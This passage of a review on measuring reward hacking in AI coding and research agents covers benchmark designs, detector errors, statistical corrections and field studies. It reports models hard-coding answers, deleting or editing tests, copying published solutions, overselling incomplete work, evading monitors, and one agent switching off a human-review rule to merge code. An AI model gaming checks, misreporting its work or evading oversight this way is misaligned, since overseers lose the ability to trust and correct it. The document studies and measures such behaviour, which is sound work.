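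Thaman also ran the tasks with stricter checks and less access to files, which is close to a closed rerun. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Few successes therefore depended on the blocked exploits. The result is weaker evidence that the models could do the exploited tasks honestly, because the grader had probably been rejecting many of the exploits already, and blocking a rejected exploit can't reduce the success rate. In one earlier run, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible results for a machine-learning task, which passed the visible checks but failed the recomputation.

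Because the tasks can be solved honestly, the benchmark also shows how models behave when they have a choice. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, every model's exploit rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, which is too small an increase to be reliable on its own, but a rise across all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

### Fresh parallel tests

These designs focus on what an agent does during a run, but a model may have learned about the test in training. Even a held-out test is of little use if the model remembers it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this on Terminal-Bench. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, the model's answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

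While solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A judge model identified these cases. Some may be good guesses, since choirs, for example, have fairly standard vocal ranges, but guessing wouldn't easily explain why the newer model stated such requirements so much more often.

Evaluators can respond with their own audit test. An early example is GSM1k, from 2024. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), its makers commissioned 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading model families showed little or no drop.

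The models with larger drops were also generally more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship was only moderate. *Excess Separability* notes that a gap can have other causes. The new problems may be harder in some way the matching missed, or the models may have adapted to the style of GSM8K without memorising its questions.

*VeRA* (2026) reduces the matching problem by keeping the calculation in each question and changing the inputs. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 94.9% for the original questions and 95.2% for the new versions, so there was no sign that the original scores were inflated. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points on the new versions, and every model did worse.

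Familiarity with the problems explains the drop better than the possibility that new inputs make hard problems harder. The researchers checked this with Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as difficult but much less widely used. The drop appeared only on hard problems that had circulated widely, and it was twice as large for the competition year that had circulated longer.

MaxxBench, introduced by Lo and Lo in 2026, does something similar for coding agents. It uses 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark that, according to Epoch AI, consists of original tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

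| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The researchers ran each original task four times and each modified task twice. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. But the modifications may have made the tasks harder. To separate difficulty from familiarity, evaluators would need a control like the one in *VeRA*, or a model that had finished training before the original tasks appeared.

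A parallel test compares average scores, so it can't classify individual runs, including mixed ones. It also misses exploits that work equally well on both tests. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of the tasks in each set and passes another 10% by tampering with the verifier. The model scores 70% on both, so there is no gap even though both scores are 10 points too high. Fresh tasks can reveal inflation from preparation, but evaluators still have to check the runs for cheating.

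### Which designs resemble school audits

The table shows what each design observes about a run and how it treats one that contains both an exploit and correct work.

| Design | Exploit attempted? | Verifier passed it? | Work correct? | Mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests (SpecBench) | Not observed | Yes, on the visible tests | Yes, as far as the held-out tests reach | Look like honest successes |
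| Impossible tasks (*ImpossibleBench*) | Only if it led to a pass | Yes | Not checked separately | Count as cheating if they pass |
| Known answer beside a loophole (*Countdown-Code*) | Only if a wrong answer passed | Yes | Yes, exactly | Count as honest |
| Planted exploits (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth and colleagues) | Yes, for the planted exploits | Yes | Yes, but it may not show ability after a hack | Count as hacks |
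| Shortcuts in the data (*BAITBENCH*) | Only if it affected the submission | Public score | Held-out score | Abandoned exploits usually don't count |
| Shortcuts in the workflow (Thaman) | Yes, for exploits that the rules recognise | Yes, by recomputation | Yes, but copied answers also count | Count as both a success and an exploit |
| Fresh parallel tests (GSM1k, *VeRA*, MaxxBench) | Not observed | Yes, on both tests | Not checked separately | Disappear into the averages |

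Fresh parallel tests most closely resemble an external audit test such as NAEP, and like an audit, they depend on the new test being comparable to the original.

Held-out tests are more like the audit items in a self-monitoring assessment, because they examine the same work as the main test. SpecBench's held-out tests resemble style audit items in particular, because they combine familiar requirements in new ways. The held-out data in *BAITBENCH* works similarly by removing a pattern that helped on the public test.

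These school audits have no close equivalent to impossible tasks and planted exploits, which are more like leaving the answer key on a desk and watching who picks it up. That tests conduct but shows little about how much anyone has learned. Thaman's benchmark also grades the work separately, but its record of conduct is only as reliable as the rules that decide what counts as an exploit.

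## Errors in detecting exploits and how to correct for them

Most hack rates are counts of flags. A detector, which may be a set of rules, a file monitor or an LLM judge, checks each run and flags it if it seems to contain an exploit. A false positive is a flag on a run without an exploit, and a false negative is an exploit that the detector misses. (For a verifier, by contrast, a false positive is bad work that it accepts.) Two rates describe how well a detector works:

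sensitivity = flagged runs with exploits / all runs with exploits

specificity = unflagged runs without exploits / all runs without exploits.

Nobody can calculate either rate without ground truth, which usually means that people have to read the runs.

### Three detectors on the same programs

*EvilGenie* compared three kinds of detector with human review. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems each. An agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, some tests and a script to run them, and it could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. On nine problems the tests were faulty. The table shows how many of each agent's runs on the other 145 problems had each result:

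| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Modified tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted test file | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On the nine faulty problems, Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude to three and Gemini to two.

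Held-out tests produced both kinds of error. Of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were the honest attempts mentioned earlier, each of which failed just one held-out test. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

On the well-made problems, file-edit detection found one real hack, in which Gemini modified a test script. It also flagged Gemini for deleting test files, but those deletions weren't hacks. It can't detect hard-coding, which leaves the test files unchanged.

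The LLM judges saw only the problem and the final program. *EvilGenie* tested them on the 308 runs by Codex and Claude and reports 12 confirmed hacks among these, although the results for the individual judges add up to 11. GPT-5 wrongly flagged three runs and missed two hacks. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged two and missed two, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed six. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, where a program written to satisfy the test looks like an honest mistake to a judge that can't see it.

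The 12 hacks in *EvilGenie* are not much evidence for its conclusion that LLM judges are highly effective. Catching ten of the 12 gives a sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 95%. Only four of the hacks were on well-made problems.

The true sensitivity may also be lower, because the researchers reviewed 27 submissions, nearly all flagged by some detector, and only spot-checked the rest. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* addresses the same problem in medicine, where doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients who have tested positive. If 1% of the roughly 280 unreviewed runs contained a hack, GPT-5 would have missed about three more hacks, and its sensitivity would fall to 10 out of 15, or 67%.

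### Longer runs and missing evidence

Contest programs are short, so they are probably among the easiest cases for a judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 simulated coding conversations, about half of which contained a hack. Claude wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and software engineers checked them. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are right). The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several conversations and 45% when it saw one at a time.

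Newer models still struggle to find the exact commands that carry out a hack. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted hacks into 169 real runs. Claude Opus 5 had the best F1 score, about 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands, but only 55% of the commands it named were part of a hack.

A detector can also miss an exploit because the evidence isn't in the record. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined runs in which agents had ten hours to train a small language model. The benchmark's auditors had ruled on 90 of these runs and found that 11 agents had cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model. Shi and colleagues' detector, which never saw the rulings, flagged ten of the 11. It missed the other because the record didn't include the script that prepared the training data.

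The detector flagged 23 of 91 runs, so 12 or 13 of those were runs that the auditors had cleared. These flags aren't necessarily errors, because the detector used a broader definition of cheating than the auditors did. For example, it counted agents as cheating if they repeated the same training with different random seeds and reported the luckiest result.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing evidence matters, using 456 human-labelled runs. A detector that read only the transcripts was 36% accurate. The paper's own system, which also records what happens in the evaluation software outside the agent's view, was 96% accurate.

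### When exploits are rare

Even a good detector can be misleading if few runs contain exploits. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs contain exploits, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No exploit | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.8% of the runs, more than three times the true rate, and only 190 of its 680 flags (28%) are right. If half the runs contained exploits, 95% of the flags would be right.

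*EvilGenie* cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) contained a hack. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and had a false-positive rate of 4.6%. These rates imply 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones.

Specificity also depends on what the clean runs look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for a different problem, which is spotting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harder harmless ones. If 2% of runs contained attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. An exploit detector may likewise do worse on tasks where honest agents have good reasons to open or edit test files.

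### Correcting the flagged rate

If evaluators know a detector's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged rate F is made up of correct and false flags. If p is the true rate, then

F = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (F + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.90, which recovers the true rate of 2%. The corrected rate doesn't show which 190 of the 680 flagged runs contain exploits.

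This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen introduced for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labelled runs, which makes the corrected rate less certain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance as

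[F(1 − F)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of runs in the main study, m is the number of labelled runs with exploits and r is the number of labelled runs without. For the same detector and 1,000 runs, the results are:

| How well the error rates are known | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
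| Exactly | 0.9 points | 0.3% to 3.7% |
| From 100 runs with exploits and 1,000 without | 1.2 points | 0% to 4.3% |
| From 100 runs with exploits and 100 without | 2.5 points | 0% to 7.0% |

When exploits are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. Evaluators should therefore label many more clean runs than hacked ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each first and using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

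Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same difficulty. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people.

The correction becomes unstable as sensitivity + specificity approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. At exactly 1, the detector flags clean and hacked runs at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. Moya and colleagues' proof about training logs describes such a case, in which a monitor with access only to the logs has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

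The formula can also give impossible answers. If the detector in the example flagged only 4% of runs, the corrected rate would be −1.1%. This could happen by chance, or because the specificity is higher on these runs than on the labelled ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of customer transactions in which an LLM judge found no defects and people confirmed 23. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula cannot recover these defects, whatever error rates are used.

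### When the annotators disagree

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about what counts as an exploit. Two of Luo and colleagues independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned, meaning that the solution did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They agreed on 34 of the 39, or 87.2%. Yet their score on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.25. Kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

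κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Luo and colleagues don't publish the full counts, but only one pattern fits their figures. Both annotators called 33 runs unearned and one legitimate, and the stricter annotator called the other five unearned while the more lenient one called them legitimate. The stricter annotator therefore labelled 38 of the 39 runs unearned, and the other labelled 33. Chance agreement is

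(38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 82.8%,

so kappa is (87.2 − 82.8) / (100 − 82.8), or about 0.25.

Both figures are correct. The annotators usually gave the same label, but two people who called nearly every run unearned without reading it would also usually agree. Luo and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which assumes 50% chance agreement. That seems too low for a sample in which almost every run got the same label. When the annotators also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes, they agreed on fewer runs (31), but kappa rose to 0.54 because the labels were more evenly spread.

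The automated judges matched the annotators on all 31 of those runs. This is encouraging, but the sample excludes the runs that people found hardest. Only one of the 31 was legitimate, so the sample gives almost no evidence of how often the judges would flag a legitimate pass.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by using tests as ground truth, but tests are often wrong too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the known fix on a range of inputs. For 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix.

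With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three attempts, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A patch that behaves differently from the fix isn't always wrong. For just 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches differed from the fix on an input that the task description mentioned.

Three other tasks had looked exploitable to Sonnet 4, but the supposed exploits were the real fixes. When Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 part of the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched the correct fix. The model had tried to cheat but solved the task instead, often because the correct repair was the shortest patch that would pass.

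Rajan also checked 873 runs that had passed their tests, taken from a set that developers had used to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model judged 60 of the patches (6.9%) to be wrong. A second model flagged 56 of those and 32 others, so the rate is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the patches. One wrong patch recognised the test's random seeds and returned stored answers, which is plainly an exploit. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which may just be unfinished work. The 6.9% therefore measures how many of the passing patches were wrong for any reason, and the hack rate is probably lower.

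Better tests can change scores substantially. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project that strengthened a benchmark's tests and rejected 19.7% of the patches that had previously passed. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. If evaluators used such tests to detect exploits, they would mistake honest programs for exploits. Automatically generated tests can make this worse. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the known fix.

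### Errors that differ between models

The Rogan–Gladen correction works for comparing two models only if the error rates it uses hold for both. *EvilGenie* suggests that they often won't. The deleted test files that caused false positives were all Gemini's, and the heuristic solutions that the held-out tests failed to catch were all Claude's.

Suppose two models both use exploits in 2% of runs, and the detector's sensitivity is 95% for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first model but 90% for the second, which often tidies up test files. The detector flags 6.8% of the first model's runs and 11.7% of the second's. If evaluators assume a specificity of 95% for both, the corrected rates are 2% and 7.4%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the models from 4.9 to 5.4 percentage points, even though their true rates are the same.

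Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with LLM judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. One judge's raw marks put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put the more accurate model ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

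A detector's error rates can also differ between prompts given to the same model. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that checked whether models made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The scorer measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while a separate LLM rater measured only 2.3. Studies that compare hack rates with and without a warning could have the same problem if the warning changes how honest runs look.

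Mixed runs cause a similar problem because some detectors catch an exploit only when the work is wrong. Of the two invented models described earlier, A passed with an exploit in 30 of its 100 runs, 20 of them with correct work, and B passed with an exploit in 12, all with wrong work. Suppose held-out tests catch every exploit with wrong work, miss every exploit with correct work, and raise no false alarms. They then flag 10 of A's runs and 12 of B's, so their sensitivity across both models is 22/42, or 52%. Dividing each model's flagged rate by that figure gives hack rates of 19% for A and 23% for B, when the true rates are 30% and 12%.

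Evaluators can avoid assuming error rates by reading every flagged run and a random sample of the others, separately for each model. In the example with 10,000 runs, reading the 680 flagged runs would turn up 190 exploits. If a random sample of 500 unflagged runs contained none, then fewer than about 0.6% of all unflagged runs would contain exploits, with 95% confidence. The true rate would then be between 1.9% and 2.5%, a much narrower range than the correction usually gives. But someone has to read nearly 1,200 runs for each model, and careful readers may still disagree about some of them.

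## Whether a hack rate measures a tendency to cheat

Even a perfect count of exploits only shows how often a model used them in one set of runs. People usually take a high hack rate as a sign that the model is inclined to cheat, and expect the model to behave the same way in their own work. Nobody can observe an inclination directly, so inferring one requires evidence beyond the count.

### Construct validity

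Psychologists have the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety and intelligence. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea in 1955, argued that researchers should establish a test's validity by checking many predictions about how its scores relate to other things. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, describes two such checks. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence), and they should not simply track measures of something else (discriminant evidence).

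In 1989 Samuel Messick described two general ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can pick up something irrelevant. A benchmark that plants only one kind of exploit leaves out all the others. *BAITBENCH* has an example of the second problem. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest hack rate of the seven agents tested, at 20.8%, but largely because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50%.

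AI researchers have started to apply these ideas to benchmarks more generally. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in how they define, sample and score the abilities they are meant to measure. That year, Salaudeen and colleagues proposed that evaluators start with the claim they want to make and work out what evidence they need to support it.

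That proposal resembles the work of Michael Kane, who treats validation as an argument with several steps. One step goes from a person's answers to a score, another from the score to results on similar tests, and another from there to life outside the test. Suppose a detector flags 20% of a model's passes on a coding benchmark, and someone concludes that the model tends to cheat. That argument has at least five steps:

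| Step | What has to be true | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | About 20% of the passes really contain exploits | Detector errors |
| Interpretation | Those exploits were cheating | Unclear rules, faulty tests |
| Generalisation | The model would do the same on similar tasks | Unusual tasks or wording, too few runs |
| Extrapolation | It would also cheat in other ways and in real work | Different opportunities, awareness of being tested |
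| Explanation | The cause is an inclination of the model | Difficulty, lack of honest options, skill at finding exploits |

### Following one rate through the steps

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, report a rate that shows where such an argument can fail. They examined 480 runs by GPT-5.5 on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark. The model passed 283 times, and their detector judged 65% of those passes misleading. In most of the misleading passes, the agent had found the paper the problem was based on and copied its solution.

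The scoring step is fairly accurate. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the detector caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the other 15 runs. Correcting for those error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true hack rate of about 82%, although 15 runs are too few to estimate specificity precisely.

The argument goes wrong in how it interprets the result. Shao and colleagues ask whether the score reflects the intended ability, and they point out that ordinary searching can follow every rule and still invalidate the measurement. In another benchmark, they found that an empty submission received full marks without any strategy on the agent's part. Their 65% is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstates the model's scientific ability, but weak evidence about the model's conduct.

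Generalising from it would be risky too. Most of the other runs in the study came from Claude Opus 4.8, and the share with misleading scores ranged from 24 of 36 on the AutoLab benchmark to none of 139 on MLS-Bench Lite. Shao and colleagues conclude that these failures depend on which shortcuts a benchmark makes available. A model can't copy an answer it can't reach, so a low rate may just mean that the evaluators secured the test well.

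### Other reasons for a high or low rate

Difficulty clearly affects the hack rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made games harder while keeping the same exploits available, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in a word game or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Across most of the five models and three games, the hack rate rose steadily over five levels of difficulty. In *BAITBENCH*, agents hacked 70.7% of the time when they had 100 rows of data to learn from, and 47.9% of the time when they had 100,000. More data makes the honest pattern easier to find. One of the three *BAITBENCH* tasks did not follow this trend, perhaps because its shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score however much data there was.

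A model that can solve most tasks honestly rarely gets stuck, so it may have a low hack rate on an easy benchmark regardless of its tendency to cheat. The same model could have a much higher hack rate on a harder benchmark.

The wording of the instructions matters less predictably. Rogero, whose review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers much of this evidence, reprints a comparison that METR made in 2025:

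| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Avoid shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

People often cite these figures to show that models ignore instructions. All five percentages could come from as few as 20 runs per instruction. If METR did 20 of each, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which chance could easily explain. A large effect would still have been visible, and none of the instructions had one.

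Later studies found that the effect of a warning against shortcuts depends on the model and the task. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning lowered GPT-5.4's hack rate by 24 percentage points, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8, and had no significant effect on four of the other models. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on tasks that nobody could complete honestly. On coding problems, a warning cut Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0% and that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.0% to 37.5%. On tasks that involved operating a computer, however, Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

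If a clear prohibition greatly reduces a model's hack rate, part of the original rate may have come from uncertainty about what was allowed. The rate under an explicit prohibition better measures willingness to break rules, though it misses models that cheat only when it isn't forbidden.

Faulty tests can leave a model with no good way to finish. *Why do models task game* gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a programming task with an incorrect test that it could not edit, and no way to contact the user. The model hard-coded an answer in 12.2% of runs. That rate fell to 0.4% when the model could ask the user a question, and to 0.04% when it could edit the tests, presumably because it corrected the faulty test instead. *ImpossibleBench* would count such an edit as cheating, so letting the model edit tests could reduce hard-coding but raise the hack rate as *ImpossibleBench* measures it.

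Models also respond to whether anyone is checking. In one run from the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to speed up a chart without changing how it looked. It twice undid changes that spoiled the chart, and wrote more than once that the automatic checks would not catch this kind of fault. It then submitted a spoiled version without mentioning the problem. Such behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs, but a benchmark with an obvious grader might never have revealed it.

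A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw more awareness of testing in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, good or bad. Awareness of testing can also lead to more cheating. Rogero describes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16.

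Models may still have an inclination to cheat. METR found that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them but used them anyway, so ignorance of what users want doesn't fully explain the cheating. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that comes closer to isolating an inclination. They trained OpenAI's o3 further to give it beliefs about what its users and its grading software each preferred, then tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so at later stages of its original training. Because the experiment changes only what the model believes, opportunity and difficulty are less of a problem than they are for a hack rate.

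### Whether different hack rates agree

If hack rates reflect one general tendency, models that often use one kind of exploit should often use others. The separate rates that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* published for 12 models give a correlation of about 0.01 between how often a model opened a hidden solution and how often it exploited a bug in the rules. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate for hidden solutions (56%) but a below-average rate for bugs (32%), while Qwen3.6 Plus had the highest rate for bugs (50%) but opened a hidden solution in only 12% of sequences. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.58, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but these results don't support predicting one rate from the other.

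*Why do models task game* looked for a broader pattern in 20 models. Those that often invented instructions for nonexistent software also tended to hard-code answers to an impossible coding problem. The relationship was statistically significant, but it came from the models at the extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. A second measure of overconfidence, which the researchers considered cleaner, was only moderately related to cheating, and the sample was too small to confirm the relationship.

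The researchers suggest that a general habit of bluffing could explain the pattern, but they say differences between companies could also explain it. OpenAI's and Google's models clustered at the high end of both measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 was at the low end. If Anthropic puts more effort into both problems, the two rates would rise and fall together across companies even if the behaviours were unrelated within each model.

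### Whether abler models cheat more

Rogero's review finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor's study found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. *EvilGenie* could support either view, because GPT-5 solved the most problems honestly but also hard-coded answers to more of the faulty problems than either of the other agents.

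Some of this disagreement would arise even if all models were equally inclined to cheat. Let s be the chance that a model solves a task honestly, a the chance that it tries an exploit when it can't, and k the chance that the exploit works. Then

attempts per run = (1 − s)a

exploits per pass = (1 − s)ak / (s + (1 − s)ak)

passes on impossible tasks = ak.

The two invented models below have the same value of a, so they are equally willing to cheat when stuck.

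| | Weaker model | Abler model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a task honestly (s) | 20% | 80% |
| Tries an exploit when stuck (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Makes the exploit work (k) | 20% | 90% |
| Attempts per run | 40% | 10% |
| Exploits per pass | 29% | 10% |
| Passes on impossible tasks | 10% | 45% |

The more capable model looks far more honest on ordinary tasks because it rarely needs to cheat. It looks far less honest on impossible tasks because its exploits work. *ImpossibleBench* measures something like the last row. Ordinary bugs in weaker models' programs may explain part of the *SpecBench* result.

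The ranking of two models can reverse in a similar way in real data. In Shao and colleagues' audit, 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's passes on Frontier Science were misleading, compared with 65.0% of GPT-5.5's, a difference small enough to be chance. But GPT-5.5 passed more often, so misleading passes made up about 38% of its 480 runs, compared with about 31% of Kimi's 480.

Definitions don't explain everything, though, because *ImpossibleBench* used the same one for every company's models and Claude models still went against the trend. Cursor's closed rerun suggested that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the tasks on which it looked up the fix, so it wasn't cheating only when stuck. Its developer's training choices probably matter as much as its ability. Ability was also a very weak predictor of how often the 12 models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hacked. The correlation between their average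 hack rates and their win rates in games without a hack is about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest player, Google's Gemma 4.

### Whether benchmarks predict conduct in real work

The best evidence about real use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026. It examined about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. An LLM judge looked for monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review. Overselling means making the work seem to the user more complete or better tested than it is. The judge also marked cases as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

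| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% (severe: 1.9%) | 0.7% (severe: 0.0%) |
| Overselling | 34.7% (severe: 1.8%) | 5.7% (severe: 0.1%) |

In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule requiring human review, merged its code into the project's main version, and then switched the rule back on. This is very close to tampering with a verifier, except that no benchmark score was at stake. So the behaviour that benchmarks are designed to detect also occurs in ordinary work, which gives the extrapolation step some support.

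The size of the rate is harder to generalize from one set of sessions to another. Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own, and opportunity may again be part of the reason, since many coding sessions have no review or check to evade. Agents evaded checks in 14.7% of the public sessions, but if only a third of those sessions had a check, the rate where evasion was possible was about 44%. One user's sessions contained 41 of the severe cases, nearly half of the total, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. A careful user can therefore record more violations than one who sets no rules.

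*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* charts rates for six Claude models in these sessions. Two of them also appear in *BAITBENCH*, so it is possible to check whether the one that cheated more on the benchmark also behaved worse in the sessions. Opus 4.6 hacked slightly more than Sonnet 4.6 on *BAITBENCH* (76% against 69%). In the public sessions it also evaded monitors more often (16.0% against 11.5%), but it oversold its work less often (34.5% against 39.6%). Even the agreement on monitor evasion is weak evidence, because people used the models for different tasks. Transluce warns that this makes comparisons between models unreliable and says that a fair one would need to replay the same tasks with each model.

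Several of these rates can be compared for Opus 4.6. Rogero reports the first, from METR's tests with an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode.

| Where evaluators measured it | Opus 4.6's rate |
|---|---|
| MirrorCode, attempted hacks | About 80% |
| *BAITBENCH*, optional shortcuts in data | 76.1% |
| Impossible coding problems, no warning | 45.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, no warning | 24.0% |
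| Public coding sessions, monitor evasion | 16.0% |

These rates count different things, so they don't contradict one another, but any one of them alone is a poor guide to how the model will behave elsewhere. It is meaningful to say that Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcut in about 76% of *BAITBENCH* runs, but not that it "cheats 76% of the time."

### Comparing two versions of a model

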